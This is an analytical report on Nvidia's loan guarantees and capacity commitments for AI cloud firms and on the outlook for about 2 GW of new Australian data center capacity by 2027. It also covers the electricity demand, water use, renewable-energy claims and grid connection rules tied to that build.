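**The US$3.5 billion** covers data center halls, not GPUs. If an AI cloud company stops paying rent on a hall, Nvidia has to pay the owner. The guaranteed amount falls as tenants make their payments over five to seven years, and tenants have set aside US$712 million as security. The guaranteed total was almost the same in January as in July, so the June agreements with Sharon AI and Firmus seem to have added little or nothing to it. Nvidia's support for those two companies is more likely part of the US$36 billion.

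The US$20 billion in rent could cause Nvidia more trouble than the amount alone suggests. Nvidia has signed leases of about fifteen years that begin between its 2028 and 2029 financial years, and it hopes other companies will take them over. If they don't, Nvidia will have to pay for data center space it did not plan to use. About US$17 billion of the rent is due in its 2032 financial year or later.

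Nvidia separately reports another US$29 billion of cloud services. It is renting this computing to develop its own AI models and software for self-driving cars, so the spending is closer to an ordinary business cost than to support for a customer, though some of the money may go to companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

The Ohio guarantees make up almost two-thirds of the US$164.5 billion. They support OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, at a site owned by SB Energy. The Information's headline, *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, is misleading because most of that total supports OpenAI rather than neoclouds. Dina more accurately describes it as support for neoclouds "and other large customers". The total also includes more than US$7 billion that Nvidia has invested, or agreed to invest, in AI cloud companies.

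By the end of October, Nvidia's guarantees had risen to US$118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Ohio still accounted for US$105 billion, so the other guarantees had grown from US$3.5 billion to about US$13 billion in three months. The US$118 billion excludes Nvidia's promises to take capacity, so it can't be compared directly with the US$164.5 billion.

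### When Nvidia would have to pay

All these guarantees are maximum amounts, and Nvidia pays only if a partner defaults and the other conditions are met. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, discussed the conditions with analysts in mid-November. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that the Ohio guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computers are under way.

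Kress had already described the main principle in August, although Technopolis News says Nvidia had not made this public before. Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress as saying that the guarantees take effect in phases and that one condition is that the data centers are ready for service. Nvidia's July filing also links the guarantees to the start of each lease. The first phase should be ready in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028.

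Under such terms, Nvidia takes the risk that a tenant stops paying, but not the risk that the building is never finished. The terms for AI cloud companies' leases may differ, but if they are similar, Nvidia would not help the owners and lenders of unfinished Australian data halls with delays.

Nvidia can afford large losses. It earned a net profit of US$65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October, or about US$5 billion a week. The most it could owe Sharon AI over six years is less than one week's profit. Its promises to take capacity and its July lease guarantees for AI cloud companies total US$39.5 billion, less than eight weeks' profit.

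The comparison is less reassuring if demand for AI computing falls. AI cloud companies would then be most likely to lose customers, and Nvidia would have to pay on its guarantees just as it sold fewer chips and its profit shrank. Its shares in AI companies would probably lose value too, and it has committed to spending US$279 billion on parts and manufacturing capacity. Banks call this "wrong-way risk" because the guarantee is most likely to be needed when the guarantor is weakest.

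Nvidia would probably survive such a downturn, but it might offer no new support, which is the more immediate risk for Australia. The only agreement of this kind announced for an Australian site is Sharon AI's, which covers 72 MW, less than 4% of the 2 GW target. Most of the remaining capacity depends on borrowing by data center owners and on contracts with customers. If Nvidia offered no new support, AI cloud companies that hoped for terms like Sharon AI's would not get them.

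### Does Nvidia finance its own demand?

Critics call Nvidia's deals "circular financing". In the simplest version, Nvidia invests in an AI cloud company, which uses the money to buy Nvidia chips. Nvidia reports the sale as revenue, its share price rises, and it can afford more investments. With credit support, the customer can buy the chips without any cash from Nvidia, because Nvidia's promise lets it borrow the money from someone else.

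The Information describes Nvidia as "something of a central bank" for companies that expand the market for its chips. American venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) argues that Nvidia is paying for growth outside the biggest cloud companies. Nvidia's sales to those companies rose 13% in the July quarter, while its sales to all other customers rose 25%. Over the same period, the average time Nvidia waited for payment rose from 45 to 60 days, and customers' unpaid bills reached US$63 billion.

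The unpaid bills are weak evidence of how much Nvidia supports companies like Sharon AI. Nvidia says it offers longer payment terms, from 90 days to a year, in certain cases to customers with investment-grade credit, which young AI cloud companies rarely have. Tunguz's total of US$581 billion for commitments, guarantees, leases and shareholdings is also a poor measure of customer support, because it includes the US$279 billion Nvidia plans to spend with its own suppliers.

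Dina writes that Nvidia holds US$99 billion in shares of companies that buy its chips. That figure matches the value of all the shareholdings in Nvidia's July accounts, which also include shares in companies that finance data centers. The total also reflects gains in share prices, so Nvidia did not give its customers that much cash.

Firmus is a better example for the critics. Nvidia is its supplier and shareholder, receives a share of its rent in Batam, and promises to support it there if customers don't come. After investors rejected the price of Firmus's shares, Nvidia discussed putting in more money. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of Firmus's growth depends on Nvidia.

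The main reply to the concern that the financing is circular is that independent customers have signed contracts for the computing. Many large contracts of this kind are take-or-pay, so the customer owes money for the agreed capacity even if demand is lower than forecast and the capacity goes unused. Firmus has a global technology company as its customer in Melbourne, Sharon AI has a US$1.32 billion contract with an AI lab, and IREN has Microsoft. If these customers pay with money they earned elsewhere, the financing is not circular, even if Nvidia helped to arrange it.

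The rise in H100 rents during 2026 also supports this reply. Nvidia's promises alone would not raise rents, because they add GPUs to the market, which should push rents down. People are renting the chips because they have work for them.

Other evidence that Nvidia's supporters cite is less useful. In *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, Gerut (2026) reports that the company expects revenue to grow 70% in its next financial year and presents the forecast as an answer to the critics. But vendor financing would also raise sales, at least for a while, so fast growth doesn't show whether the critics are right. The technology analyst Dan Ives told Estrada (2026) that Nvidia's results helped put some financing concerns to rest, but he added that the debt issue "is not going away".

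A take-or-pay contract also depends on the customer's ability to pay. Microsoft can pay for GPUs it doesn't need, but an AI startup that loses its investors cannot, even if its contract requires it to. Nvidia accepted this point when it introduced credit support, arguing that startups' long-term commitments had not been enough to persuade lenders. The take-or-pay argument is therefore strong for sites rented to large technology companies, but much weaker for the startups that the new model is meant to serve.

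Nvidia's largest cloud and internet customers, which mostly pay from their own profits, accounted for about half of its revenue in the July quarter, so on present evidence the claim that Nvidia finances its own demand is exaggerated for the company as a whole. The claim is more accurate for Sharon AI, where Nvidia's commitment probably makes up more than half of contracted income. Later filings should show whether outside customers replace Nvidia's commitment there. If they do, Nvidia's US$36 billion commitment will shrink as existing sites fill up, although new agreements could offset the decline in the total.

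Nvidia may sign fewer such agreements under its new leadership. According to Technopolis News, Kress reportedly cut the Ohio guarantee from a proposed US$250 billion to US$105 billion while Huang was still in charge. In November she told analysts that Nvidia was not changing its policy but was "taking a very strong look" at which companies to help. Firmus still needed new money then, and its talks with Nvidia had begun under Huang.

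## Whether 2 gigawatts can be ready by 2027

The eight partners will probably add 0.6 to 0.8 GW of new, powered data halls in Australia by the end of 2027. Adding 2 GW by then looks unachievable, even on generous assumptions. Nvidia could still claim to have met its target, because some readings of "up to a 2-gigawatt buildout by 2027" are very easy to satisfy.

### What would count as ready

"Up to" sets no minimum, so a much smaller result would technically fit. It is also unclear what has to be ready. Nvidia wrote of "land, power and shell", while TNW reported 2 GW of "AI compute", which implies installed GPUs. The table gives an estimate for each reading.

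| What counts as ready | New capacity by the end of 2027 | Including existing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Land with an agreed grid connection | 2.6 GW, already reached | 3.6–3.9 GW |
| Finished halls, with or without power | 0.5–1.3 GW | 1.5–2.6 GW |
| Finished halls with power | 0.4–1.3 GW | 1.4–2.6 GW |
| Nvidia systems running at AI cloud companies | 0.2–0.3 GW | 0.2–0.4 GW |

On the loosest reading, which counts all capacity with a grid connection agreement, the partners had passed 2 GW before the announcement. Sites under construction account for about 1.8 GW, assuming they all have agreements. IREN has signed an agreement for another 800 MW at Bundey, but that site will have no grid power before 2028.

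The last row covers Firmus's sites, Sharon AI's rented halls and a small allowance for ResetData and Megaport. The true figure could be higher, because the largest customers of CDC and NEXTDC have not disclosed what hardware they will install. CDC's American customer could have roughly 210 MW by then, and if it fills that capacity with Nvidia systems, the upper estimate rises to 0.6 GW.

The estimates here use 31 December 2027 as the deadline, which is the more generous reading of "by 2027". If the deadline is 1 January 2027, less than a month remains, and the partners have only about 1.0 to 1.3 GW of operating capacity.

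Nvidia may also have meant 2 GW as the total power of the sites. If cooling and other building systems use a fifth of that, as in Nvidia's 100 MW example, the partners would need only 1.6 GW for the computers, which is still more than the high estimate of 1.3 GW.

Counting existing capacity makes the biggest difference to the estimate for powered halls. The range is then 1.4 to 2.6 GW, so the partners could reach the 2 GW target while building far less than 2 GW of new capacity.

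### Capacity by partner

The next table covers only Australia. "New by the end of 2027" means halls that owners finish and power after June 2026, the date of most of the companies' figures. The ranges are estimates, and the totals leave out capacity that appears under two companies.

| Partner | Operating now | Under construction | New by the end of 2027 | Due later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 450–505 MW | 755–810 MW | 210–440 MW | 370–600 MW |
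| NEXTDC | 278 MW | 522 MW | 105–290 MW | 230–415 MW |
| AirTrunk | 280–555 MW | Over 400 MW | 0–200 MW | 550–750 MW |
| Firmus | 42 MW, probably within CDC's figure | Up to 104 MW | 50–130 MW | 350–430 MW |
| Sharon AI | About 1 MW in mid-2026 | Rents its halls | 0–185 MW | No figure |
| IREN | None | None yet | None | 800 MW |
| ResetData | No figure | No figure | 0–20 MW | No figure |
| Megaport | No figure | No figure | 0–20 MW | No figure |
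| **Total** | **1.0–1.3 GW** | **About 1.8 GW** | **0.4–1.3 GW** | **2.3–3.0 GW** |

CDC's low figure comes from its 555 MW contract. Infratil expects that capacity to become operational between April 2027 and March 2029. Nine of those 24 months fall in 2027, so adding the same amount each month would give about 210 MW by the end of that year. The low figure excludes CDC's smaller contracts because the company already had about 200 MW of finished space that customers had not taken up. The high figure comes from spreading all 810 MW under construction evenly from June 2026 to March 2029.

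For NEXTDC, the high figure is based on the company's August plan to add more than 400 MW of built capacity in the two years to June 2028. Three-quarters of that period falls before the end of 2027, which gives about 290 MW after subtracting work in Malaysia. The low figure assumes that neither M3 in Melbourne nor S4 in Sydney gets any new powered halls in time.

The low figure for AirTrunk's operating capacity assumes that half of the 555 MW planned at its campuses other than SYD3 and MEL2 is running, and the high figure assumes that all of it is. At the high figure, CDC, NEXTDC and AirTrunk would own more than 80% of Australia's 1.6 GW, which seems too large a share. AirTrunk expects SYD3 to be ready in mid-2028, and the high estimate for 2027 assumes that half of it opens early.

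Firmus's low figure includes half of Launceston's power supply, while its high figure includes all of it and the 26 MW research facility at Wesley Vale.

The low and high totals for new capacity are about 0.9 GW apart. CDC's construction pace accounts for 230 MW of the gap. NEXTDC, AirTrunk and Sharon AI account for almost 200 MW each, and most of the rest depends on Firmus. Sharon AI's part depends on who owns the halls it rents, not on construction speed.

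### Megawatts that appear twice

The companies' headline figures add up to about 6 GW, three times Nvidia's target: 1.36 GW at CDC, 0.8 GW at NEXTDC, 1.2 GW at AirTrunk, 0.8 GW at Bundey, Firmus's 1.6 GW ambition and Sharon AI's 212 MW. This total mixes operating data halls with distant plans, and it counts some space twice, once for the owner and once for the tenant.

One example is Sharon AI's five-year, US$950 million contract with a global technology company. *Sharon AI seals USD $1.32 billion cloud deal in NZ* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Sharon AI will serve this customer from several NEXTDC data centers in Australia. Sharon AI's two contracts for B300 GPUs are worth US$30,000 to US$36,000 per GPU per year, so the US$950 million contract should cover 5,000 to 6,000 GPUs. These would need roughly 10 to 15 MW, which NEXTDC already counts.

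That leaves about 185 MW of Sharon AI's Australian capacity with landlords that are hard to identify. Sharon AI adds nothing to the national total if CDC, NEXTDC or AirTrunk owns all those halls, and the full 185 MW if other companies own them. The true figure is probably in between, but Sharon AI's row starts at zero because it might add nothing, even though the company may install tens of thousands of GPUs.

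Firmus's and CDC's capacity overlapped from the start of Project Southgate. Invezz's *Nvidia and Firmus drive Australia's renewable powered AI expansion* (2025) described CDC as the host for Firmus's GPUs, and Infratil said CDC would use existing and planned data centers to accommodate Firmus's growth. Firmus's 42 MW in Melbourne is therefore probably part of CDC's operating capacity. Launceston adds to the total because Firmus owns the site. Double counting is less likely in later stages because the partnership between Firmus and CDC has ended.

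CDC's total also includes capacity in New Zealand. Infratil's *CDC independent valuation 31 March 2025* lists 44 MW in operation and 54 MW under construction in Auckland. Subtracting those 98 MW leaves CDC with about 1.26 GW in Australia, including both operating capacity and capacity under construction. The split between the two depends on how much of the 54 MW has opened since. The adjustment is approximate because CDC then counted built capacity, which is larger than the leasable capacity it reports now.

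Sharon AI's share in New Zealand is probably about 14 MW. Mitchell reports that the company's contracted capacity rose by that amount between June and the announcement of its New Zealand deal in July, while its planned GPUs rose by at least 7,000. That is 2 kW per GPU, which is normal for this hardware.

CDC also signed 14 MW of new contracts in New Zealand in the June quarter, according to Infratil. Sharon AI has not named its landlord, but the matching capacity suggests it is CDC. If so, adding up the partners' figures would count the same 14 MW twice in the Australian total, although none of it is in Australia.

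### Openings and delays since September

CDC opened the first building at Laverton in October, the clearest sign of progress since Nvidia's announcement. The most important setback came that month at M3, NEXTDC's large Melbourne site.

M3 needs a bigger power supply before customers can use its new halls. Jemena, the local electricity distributor, was upgrading a 66,000-volt line to provide it but suspended parts of the work in September. According to NEXTDC's *M3 Melbourne Power Delay and Revised FY27 Guidance* (2026), Jemena does not expect to resume before February 2027. NEXTDC now expects the first increase in supply between July 2027 and June 2028, which could be before or after Nvidia's deadline. Later increases depend on new transformers at a substation further up the network, and the first transformer is also running late.

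Construction continues inside M3's existing buildings, so NEXTDC could finish the 165 MW in progress there and still have too little electricity to run it. Those halls would count as finished shells but not as powered capacity, which explains the difference between the second and third rows of the first table.

The delay to one power line led NEXTDC to cut about A$140 million, more than a fifth, from its revenue forecast for the year to June 2027. Ganglani (2026), in *Community opposition just cost Australia's NextDC 42% of its market value*, reports that the company also put land purchases and new development projects on hold.

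That pause should hardly affect the 2027 total, because NEXTDC is still building for customers that have signed contracts, and the sites without customers, such as M5, could not have opened by 2027. In a longer-lasting change, NEXTDC now plans to avoid sites near homes and consult neighbors earlier, according to EconoTimes' *NEXTDC Shifts Data-Center Plans After Melbourne Community Backlash* (2026). This may prevent another backlash like the one at M3, but finding new sites takes time.

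CDC's investors have also asked whether its Australian sites will get power on time. Infratil passed on CDC's assurance that its delivery arrangements are "robust". The question was fair because one of CDC's Melbourne campuses is in Brooklyn, and Brooklyn Terminal Station is the substation delaying M3's later stages.

Two share sales, one canceled and one postponed, matter more for capacity after 2027. Ganglani writes that before Firmus canceled its listing, investors worried about its debt and its short record in building data centers. Four days later, AirTrunk postponed the Singapore listing of a property trust. AirTrunk already has its loan for SYD3, so that project should not need the proceeds.

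### The pace required

Australia's data center capacity grew from 1.4 to 1.6 GW in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of about 0.27 GW a year. Adding 2 GW in the 15 months to the end of 2027 would require 1.6 GW a year, six times that rate. Because DC Byte rounds its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, the true multiple could be between about four and twelve.

The low estimate of 0.4 GW is based on roughly the recent national pace of construction, and it matches the industry's count of capacity under construction in Australia. The high estimate would require about three times that pace, and some partners are much more likely than others to speed up that much.

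CDC would need to add about 73 MW a quarter to reach its high estimate, and it has already built faster than that. It added 90 MW of leasable capacity in the June quarter of 2026 and, according to Infratil, almost 200 MW of built capacity in the last quarter of 2025. The 2025 figure was exceptional, since CDC had added only about 50 MW over the previous two quarters combined. Its capacity arrives in large blocks, so one building that slips from December 2027 to January 2028 could noticeably lower the year-end total.

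NEXTDC would have to accelerate much more. It added 43 MW in the year to June 2025, according to techpartner.news' *NEXTDC attributes positive FY25 results to contracted sales, forward order book*. The site breakdown in NEXTDC's *FY26 Record Results and Record FY27 Growth Guidance* (2026) shows that it added 70 MW in Australia the following year. Reaching the high estimate would take about 190 MW a year. A result closer to the low estimate is more likely, with M3 waiting for power and S4 at its first concrete slab in August.

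The forecast of 0.6 to 0.8 GW assumes that CDC comes close to its high figure, NEXTDC stays near its low one, and Firmus opens at least half of Launceston. It includes only small contributions from AirTrunk and Sharon AI. The forecast would be too low if AirTrunk opens a large part of SYD3 early, or if Sharon AI rents mostly from companies outside Nvidia's list.

The high estimate would still be a large expansion by world standards. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, had 946 MW of IT power. Nvidia's target is more than twice that. The partners are likely to add less than 946 MW, spread over many buildings and shared with ordinary cloud customers.

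2029 looks more realistic for two gigawatts of new, powered data halls. By then AirTrunk should have finished SYD3, CDC should have delivered its 555 MW contract, and IREN could have the first part of Bundey running. NEXTDC expects its last existing contracts to start earning revenue by mid-2030, so its share may take slightly longer.

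## Electricity, water and the rules for new data centers

Two gigawatts of data center capacity running at 80% of its maximum for a year would use about 14 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity (2 GW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours). That would be about 8% of the roughly 170 TWh that Australia's eastern grid now supplies each year. Total consumption, which also includes the rooftop solar power that owners use themselves, is 205 TWh according to w.media's *AEMO*, and the extra demand would be 7% of that.

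AEMO expects mature data centers to use only about half of their grid connection's capacity, though a hall full of rented GPUs could plausibly use 80%. The table shows both rates for Nvidia's full target and for the capacity the partners are likely to add by the end of 2027.

| New capacity | Yearly use at 80% | Yearly use at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GW | 14.0 TWh | 8.8 TWh |
| 0.6–0.8 GW | 4.2–5.6 TWh | 2.6–3.5 TWh |

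Even the smaller build would roughly double the 5 TWh that data centers on the eastern grid use today, if customers filled it and used it heavily. If the 2 GW is for the computers alone, cooling and other building systems could add 9% to 30%, based on CDC's example, raising the 14 TWh to between 15 and 18 TWh.

### AEMO's forecast to 2036

AEMO produced its latest data center forecast with the consultancy Oxford Economics. The figures below come from Oxford Economics' *Data Centres Energy Demand Outlook in Australia* (2026) and AEMO's summary. They are for the Step Change scenario, which AEMO considers the most likely.

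| Year to June | Data center use, eastern grid | Share of grid supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.1 TWh | 3% |
| 2030 | 15.5 TWh | 7.8% |
| 2036 | 33.7 TWh | 13% |

In this scenario, data centers on the eastern grid add a total of 10.4 TWh by mid-2030. Nvidia's 2 GW would exceed that on its own if it ran at 80% of capacity. Even at 50%, it would leave only 1.6 TWh of growth for every other company. AEMO's forecast is therefore hard to reconcile with 2 GW of heavily used new data centers in 2027, though it is compatible with 2 GW that opens later and fills slowly.

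The forecast could easily be too low. A year earlier, the Step Change figure for 2030 was 12.0 TWh, according to *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Danne, Groom and colleagues, 2026). AEMO's long-term plan for the grid had data centers reaching about 34 TWh in 2050, but its August 2026 forecast has them reaching that amount in 2036, 14 years sooner.

To forecast data center demand, AEMO starts with what developers and network companies tell it about individual projects, then checks this against an economic outlook for cloud computing and AI. It knows of 225 projects in development totaling 67 GW, equal to more than four-fifths of the generation and storage capacity now on the grid. Its 2036 forecast works out to an average draw of only 3.8 GW, including today's data centers.

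Most of the difference comes from three assumptions: many projects are never built, sites that open take five to ten years to fill, and they then use about half of the capacity they asked for. Developers canceled 36% of the projects that AEMO was tracking in 2025. AEMO's *2026 Electricity Statement of Opportunities* (2026) puts the figure above 40% when it includes projects that slipped backward in the connection process. The New Daily (2026) adds that AEMO left out some of the data centers proposed for Queensland and did not model the planned renewable energy rules.

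AEMO does not expect a shortage of generation while the partners build their 2027 capacity, and it found no reliability gap for 2027–28 or 2029–30. If it counts only power projects that are firmly under way, supply falls short of the official standard from 2030–31 in New South Wales and Victoria, which account for 96% of data centers' electricity use on this grid. Including projects with government support delays the shortfall to 2033–34. The standard allows only 0.002% of demand to go unmet, and AEMO's *Reliability can be maintained with timely investment as demand grows* (2026) stresses that forecasting a gap does not mean forecasting a blackout.

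Until 2030, local power lines and substations are likely to delay Nvidia's partners more than a lack of power stations will. They have already delayed NEXTDC at its M3 data center.

### Why a large AI site is hard on a grid

AEMO expects mature data centers to run around the clock, with only a little more demand in working hours. This steady load is easy to predict, but it doesn't fall when solar output does. A site that draws 100 MW at noon, when Australia has plenty of solar power, also draws close to 100 MW on a winter evening, when households are heating and cooking.

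An AI site's power demand can be much less steady from second to second, because the GPUs in a training run start and stop together. Demand can fall by many megawatts and rise again almost at once. The grid must balance supply and demand at every moment to hold its frequency at 50 hertz, and ordinary power stations can't follow such fast changes. The energy storage in Nvidia's racks can smooth only the briefest swings, and site-wide batteries are optional.

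The most dangerous behavior is a mass disconnection. It happens in this order:

1. Lightning or a fallen branch causes a fault on a power line, and the voltage dips across a wide area for a fraction of a second.
2. Equipment at each data center detects the dip and switches the computers to batteries to protect them.
3. The grid loses all of that demand at once. Generators are now producing too much, so frequency and voltage rise.
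4. If they rise too far, some generators shut down to protect themselves, and the operator may go from a surplus of power to a shortage.

In July 2024, about 60 data centers in northern Virginia switched to backup power after a line fault, and the grid lost around 1,500 MW of demand. Operators kept the system running. ECD Online's *Why are large data centres facing new grid connection standards?* mentions similar incidents in Ireland and Texas and notes that some jurisdictions have stopped new connections.

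Australian operators have little experience with sites of this size. South Australia's data centers together draw an average of about 14 MW, while IREN has an agreement to connect 800 MW at Bundey.

### Connection standards

The National Electricity Rules, which have the force of law, set the technical conditions for connecting to the eastern grid. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) writes these rules, and AEMO operates the system under them. A data center must agree on its technical settings with the network company before connecting. Network companies have applied the rules inconsistently to data centers because the rules treat a large customer as a passive load that simply takes power.

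The AEMC rejected that assumption in its *Draft determination* (2026) in March. It proposed tougher standards for "large inverter-based loads", meaning big sites that take their power through electronic converters. Data centers are the main example. The draft has three important changes:

- The threshold for a large inverter-based load rises from 5 MW to 30 MW, according to Allens' *National electricity and gas rules update* (2026), so small sites avoid the extra cost.
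- Large sites have to stay connected through specified dips in voltage and changes in frequency, and return to normal demand within a set time.
- They also have to detect and respond to instability, such as a repeated swing in power that their own equipment is feeding.

PV Tech's *Australia’s AEMC proposes new standards to prevent data centre blackouts* (2026) describes another threshold at 100 MW. By size, NEXTDC's S4 and IREN's Bundey campus would fall in the top group and Firmus's Melbourne installation in the middle one.

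The AEMC formed a working group in response to technical objections to the draft. The group met in July to rework the size groups and the requirements for riding through a fault, and the AEMC moved its final decision to 29 October 2026. The final standards may therefore differ from the draft, and projects with signed connection agreements may not have to meet all of them.

Besides requirements for how large loads respond to faults, AEMO wants to monitor these loads in real time and manage them as part of the power system. It asked the AEMC for rules allowing this in July (*Operational integration and visibility of large inverter based loads*, 2026). Federal energy minister Chris Bowen went further in October, proposing that grid operators be able to make data centers power down when the grid is under stress if they lack enough reliable supply of their own, according to *Data centres without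 sufficient firm power could be switched off* (Hannam, 2026).

An AI site may cope with such orders better than a hospital's or bank's data center. A training run can pause and resume from its last saved copy, and Nvidia's DSX Flex software is designed to reduce demand on request. But the AI cloud company still has to make its loan payments, and a customer that rents GPUs for live services will not want them shut off on a hot evening.

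### CDC's "100% renewable electricity"

CDC's chief executive, Greg Boorer, did not say in Nvidia's release how CDC calculates its 100% renewable figure. Companies usually back such claims with certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour of electricity from a wind farm, solar farm or other renewable source. A company that uses a million megawatt-hours in a year and retires a million certificates can call its electricity 100% renewable.

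The certificates don't have to be for power generated in the same hours the company used it. For example, a data center that draws a constant 100 MW uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, and it could match all of that with certificates from a solar farm that produces 300 MW for eight hours. During those eight hours, the data center uses only 800 megawatt-hours, a third of its daily total, and the rest of the solar power goes to other customers. For the other sixteen hours it runs on whatever the grid is producing, which in New South Wales and Victoria includes a lot of coal power, but it still counts as 100% renewable when measured over the day.

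The age of the generator matters too. Buying a certificate from a ten-year-old wind farm gives the farm's owner some extra income, but the farm would probably have produced the same electricity anyway. If a new data center buys certificates from existing wind and solar farms and no one builds new ones, coal and gas plants have to meet the additional demand.

CDC's claim may well be accurate by the usual yearly method. It would be much more informative if CDC published its certificates, the age of the generators behind them, and the share of its demand that they cover in each hour.

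The AEMC's advice to energy ministers (AEMC, 2026) addresses both weaknesses. It recommended that data centers surrender certificates from new, additional generators and prove that new "firm" capacity backs their demand. Firm capacity is supply that can run when needed, such as batteries, hydro or gas. PV Tech's *Australia’s data centre energy rules take shape as AEMC publishes framework* (2026) points out that without the second requirement, a data center could offset its use with solar certificates and still rely on the grid every evening.

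Firming has its own drawback, because companies can meet the requirement with gas. The federal government plans to reserve some of Australia's gas for domestic customers. Gordon and Runciman (2026) argue in *The data centre black hole that could swallow Labor’s gas reservation policy* that demand from data centers could derail the scheme.

### "Zero water" cooling

Boorer's other claim, that CDC uses "zero water" cooling technologies, is more plausible if it refers to day-to-day cooling. CDC has to fill its closed loops and replace small losses, but it doesn't evaporate water to remove heat.

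Many other data centers use evaporative cooling. Evaporating about 1.5 liters of water removes one kilowatt-hour of heat. Removing all the heat from 14 TWh of computing this way would take about 21 billion liters a year, as much as 290,000 people use at 200 liters each a day. Actual use would be lower because many evaporative systems can run without water in cool weather.

Cooling a data center without evaporating water uses more electricity. Dry coolers need more fan power, and a site that needs cool water also has to run refrigeration machines in summer. In CDC's illustrative example, running the coolant at 25°C instead of 45°C uses an extra 0.18 TWh a year for each 100 MW of computers.

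"Zero water" also refers only to water used at the site. Coal-fired power stations evaporate water to cool their steam, so a data center that uses more grid power to save water can shift some of the water use to a power station. This effect should be small for a new AI hall with warm coolant and new wind or solar supply, but it can be much larger for an older hall that needs cold water on a hot evening.

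### Which new power projects exist?

Nvidia named none of the "additional power generation projects" that it expects the new capacity to support.

In October 2025, Firmus said that Project Southgate could support 5.1 GW of new wind, solar and hydro capacity, equal to about 5% of Australia's installed capacity, Wright reported. w.media's *Firmus partners CDC on Southgate to scale to 1.6 GW* reports that the new capacity would be spread across Tasmania, Victoria, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory by 2028.

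The 5.1 GW figure appears to be calculated from Firmus's future demand rather than from a list of projects. At an average output of 31% of capacity, which is reasonable for a mix of wind, solar and hydro, 5.1 GW would generate 14 TWh a year, the same amount a 1.6 GW data center program would use running continuously. At the same ratio, Firmus's first stage of about 150 MW would need under 0.5 GW of new generation. Reaching 5.1 GW depends on Firmus building all of Southgate, which looks unlikely by 2028, and on someone else building the wind and solar farms.

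According to AEMO, 9.1 GW of generation and storage in Australia reached full output in the year to June 2026, more than twice as much as in the previous year, and another 40 GW is committed or well advanced. Developers planned much of this to replace coal plants. To count as additional, a project should depend on a data center's money, for example through a long-term contract that persuades a bank to lend. Supplying the 14 TWh a year for Nvidia's full target would take about 4.6 GW of new wind farms running at 35% of capacity.

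### The rules in December 2026

Few of the rules that politicians have announced for data centers are law yet.

| Rule or policy | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| State planning approval | Noise, generator fumes, traffic, building size | Binding |
| National Electricity Rules | Technical conditions for grid connections | Binding |
| New standards for large loads | Riding through faults, responding to instability | Draft in March 2026, final decision scheduled for 29 October |
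| Federal expectations | New renewable supply, energy prices, water, skills | Not binding |
| National data center standards | Energy, water and land use | Legislation planned for early 2027 |
| New South Wales guidelines | Six principles, including new energy and water supply | Voluntary, in return for faster assessment |
| New South Wales grid access scheme | Who can connect, and on what terms | Bill introduced in August 2026 |

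The federal government published its expectations for data centers on 23 March 2026. They apply to new and expanded sites, particularly colocation, hyperscale and AI facilities, according to ECD Online's *ETU responds to govt's data centre expectations*. The government expects developers to add renewable generation and storage and avoid pushing up energy prices. It also asks them to use efficient cooling, use recycled water where available, contribute to water infrastructure costs and report publicly on their water use, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The expectations are not legally binding. The government offers faster federal approval to projects that comply, as Lokmat Times' *Australian govt sets water, energy expectations for data centres* (2026) reported.

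In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to replace the expectations with legal duties. Large data centers would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of connection costs, cut demand when the grid needs it and use water efficiently, according to MinterEllison's *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery* (2026). Albanese wanted them to be "net-generators, not net-users". On 28 July, the country's energy ministers agreed to develop a renewable energy requirement, but Queensland and the Northern Territory dissented, according to Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026).

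The dissent had an effect. On 26 August, Albanese and the state and territory leaders endorsed mandatory standards for energy, water and land use but left open where the energy should come from, according to w.media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* (2026). Michael West Media's *PM backs down on renewables mandate for data centres* (2026) treated this as a retreat. Bowen later denied that the two governments had won broad exemptions and said the standards would apply everywhere, Net Zero Compare reports. Queensland's premier was still "firm" on using coal and gas a month later, according to Hannam's *Queensland insists it will power data centres with coal and gas* (2026). Both sides can keep their positions until the government publishes a bill.

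Queensland's position matters less for Nvidia's plan than for national policy. Queensland accounts for only about 1% of the electricity that data centers use on the eastern grid, and none of the large sites the eight partners have identified is in Queensland or the Northern Territory.

The timing of the law matters more. Albanese aimed the legal duty at the "next generation" of large data centers, and Parliament will not have a bill until early 2027. By then, CDC, NEXTDC and AirTrunk will have signed contracts, secured connections and built much of their 2027 capacity. Unless the law covers sites already under construction, it will probably not apply to most of the capacity that opens by the end of 2027. It is more likely to apply to Bundey, which still needs approvals and will not have power before 2028.

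New South Wales's rules may affect the partners sooner. The state accounts for 66% of the electricity data centers use on the eastern grid, and it has more than 60 sites operating or under construction. In August it offered to assess projects within 75 days if they meet six principles, according to Infrastructure NSW's *NSW releases data centre policy framework and guidelines* (2026). Developers have to pay for additional energy and water supply and avoid passing net costs to households. The state has also asked its pricing regulator to review what data centers pay for water.

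Under its bill, the state would extend its access system for renewable energy zones to data centers and could depart from the national rules. In *Another big day for data centres…in NSW* (2026), Mallesons expects the process to be clearer and more efficient for developers, but with more costs and obligations. The change could still benefit a company like NEXTDC, since a delay at one site can cost it more than a grid fee.

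### Who pays for the grid

Data centers can raise other customers' bills in two ways. If demand grows faster than supply, expensive gas plants run more often and set the wholesale price for everyone. Network companies also build lines and substations for the data centers, and they recover much of the cost from all their customers over decades.

Projects that shrink or disappear make the network problem worse. If a network company builds for 300 MW and the data center uses only 150 MW, someone has to pay for the unused half. More than a third of projects were canceled in a year, so this risk is real. But a large customer that uses its full connection and pays its share can lower bills a little, because it helps cover the fixed costs of the existing grid.

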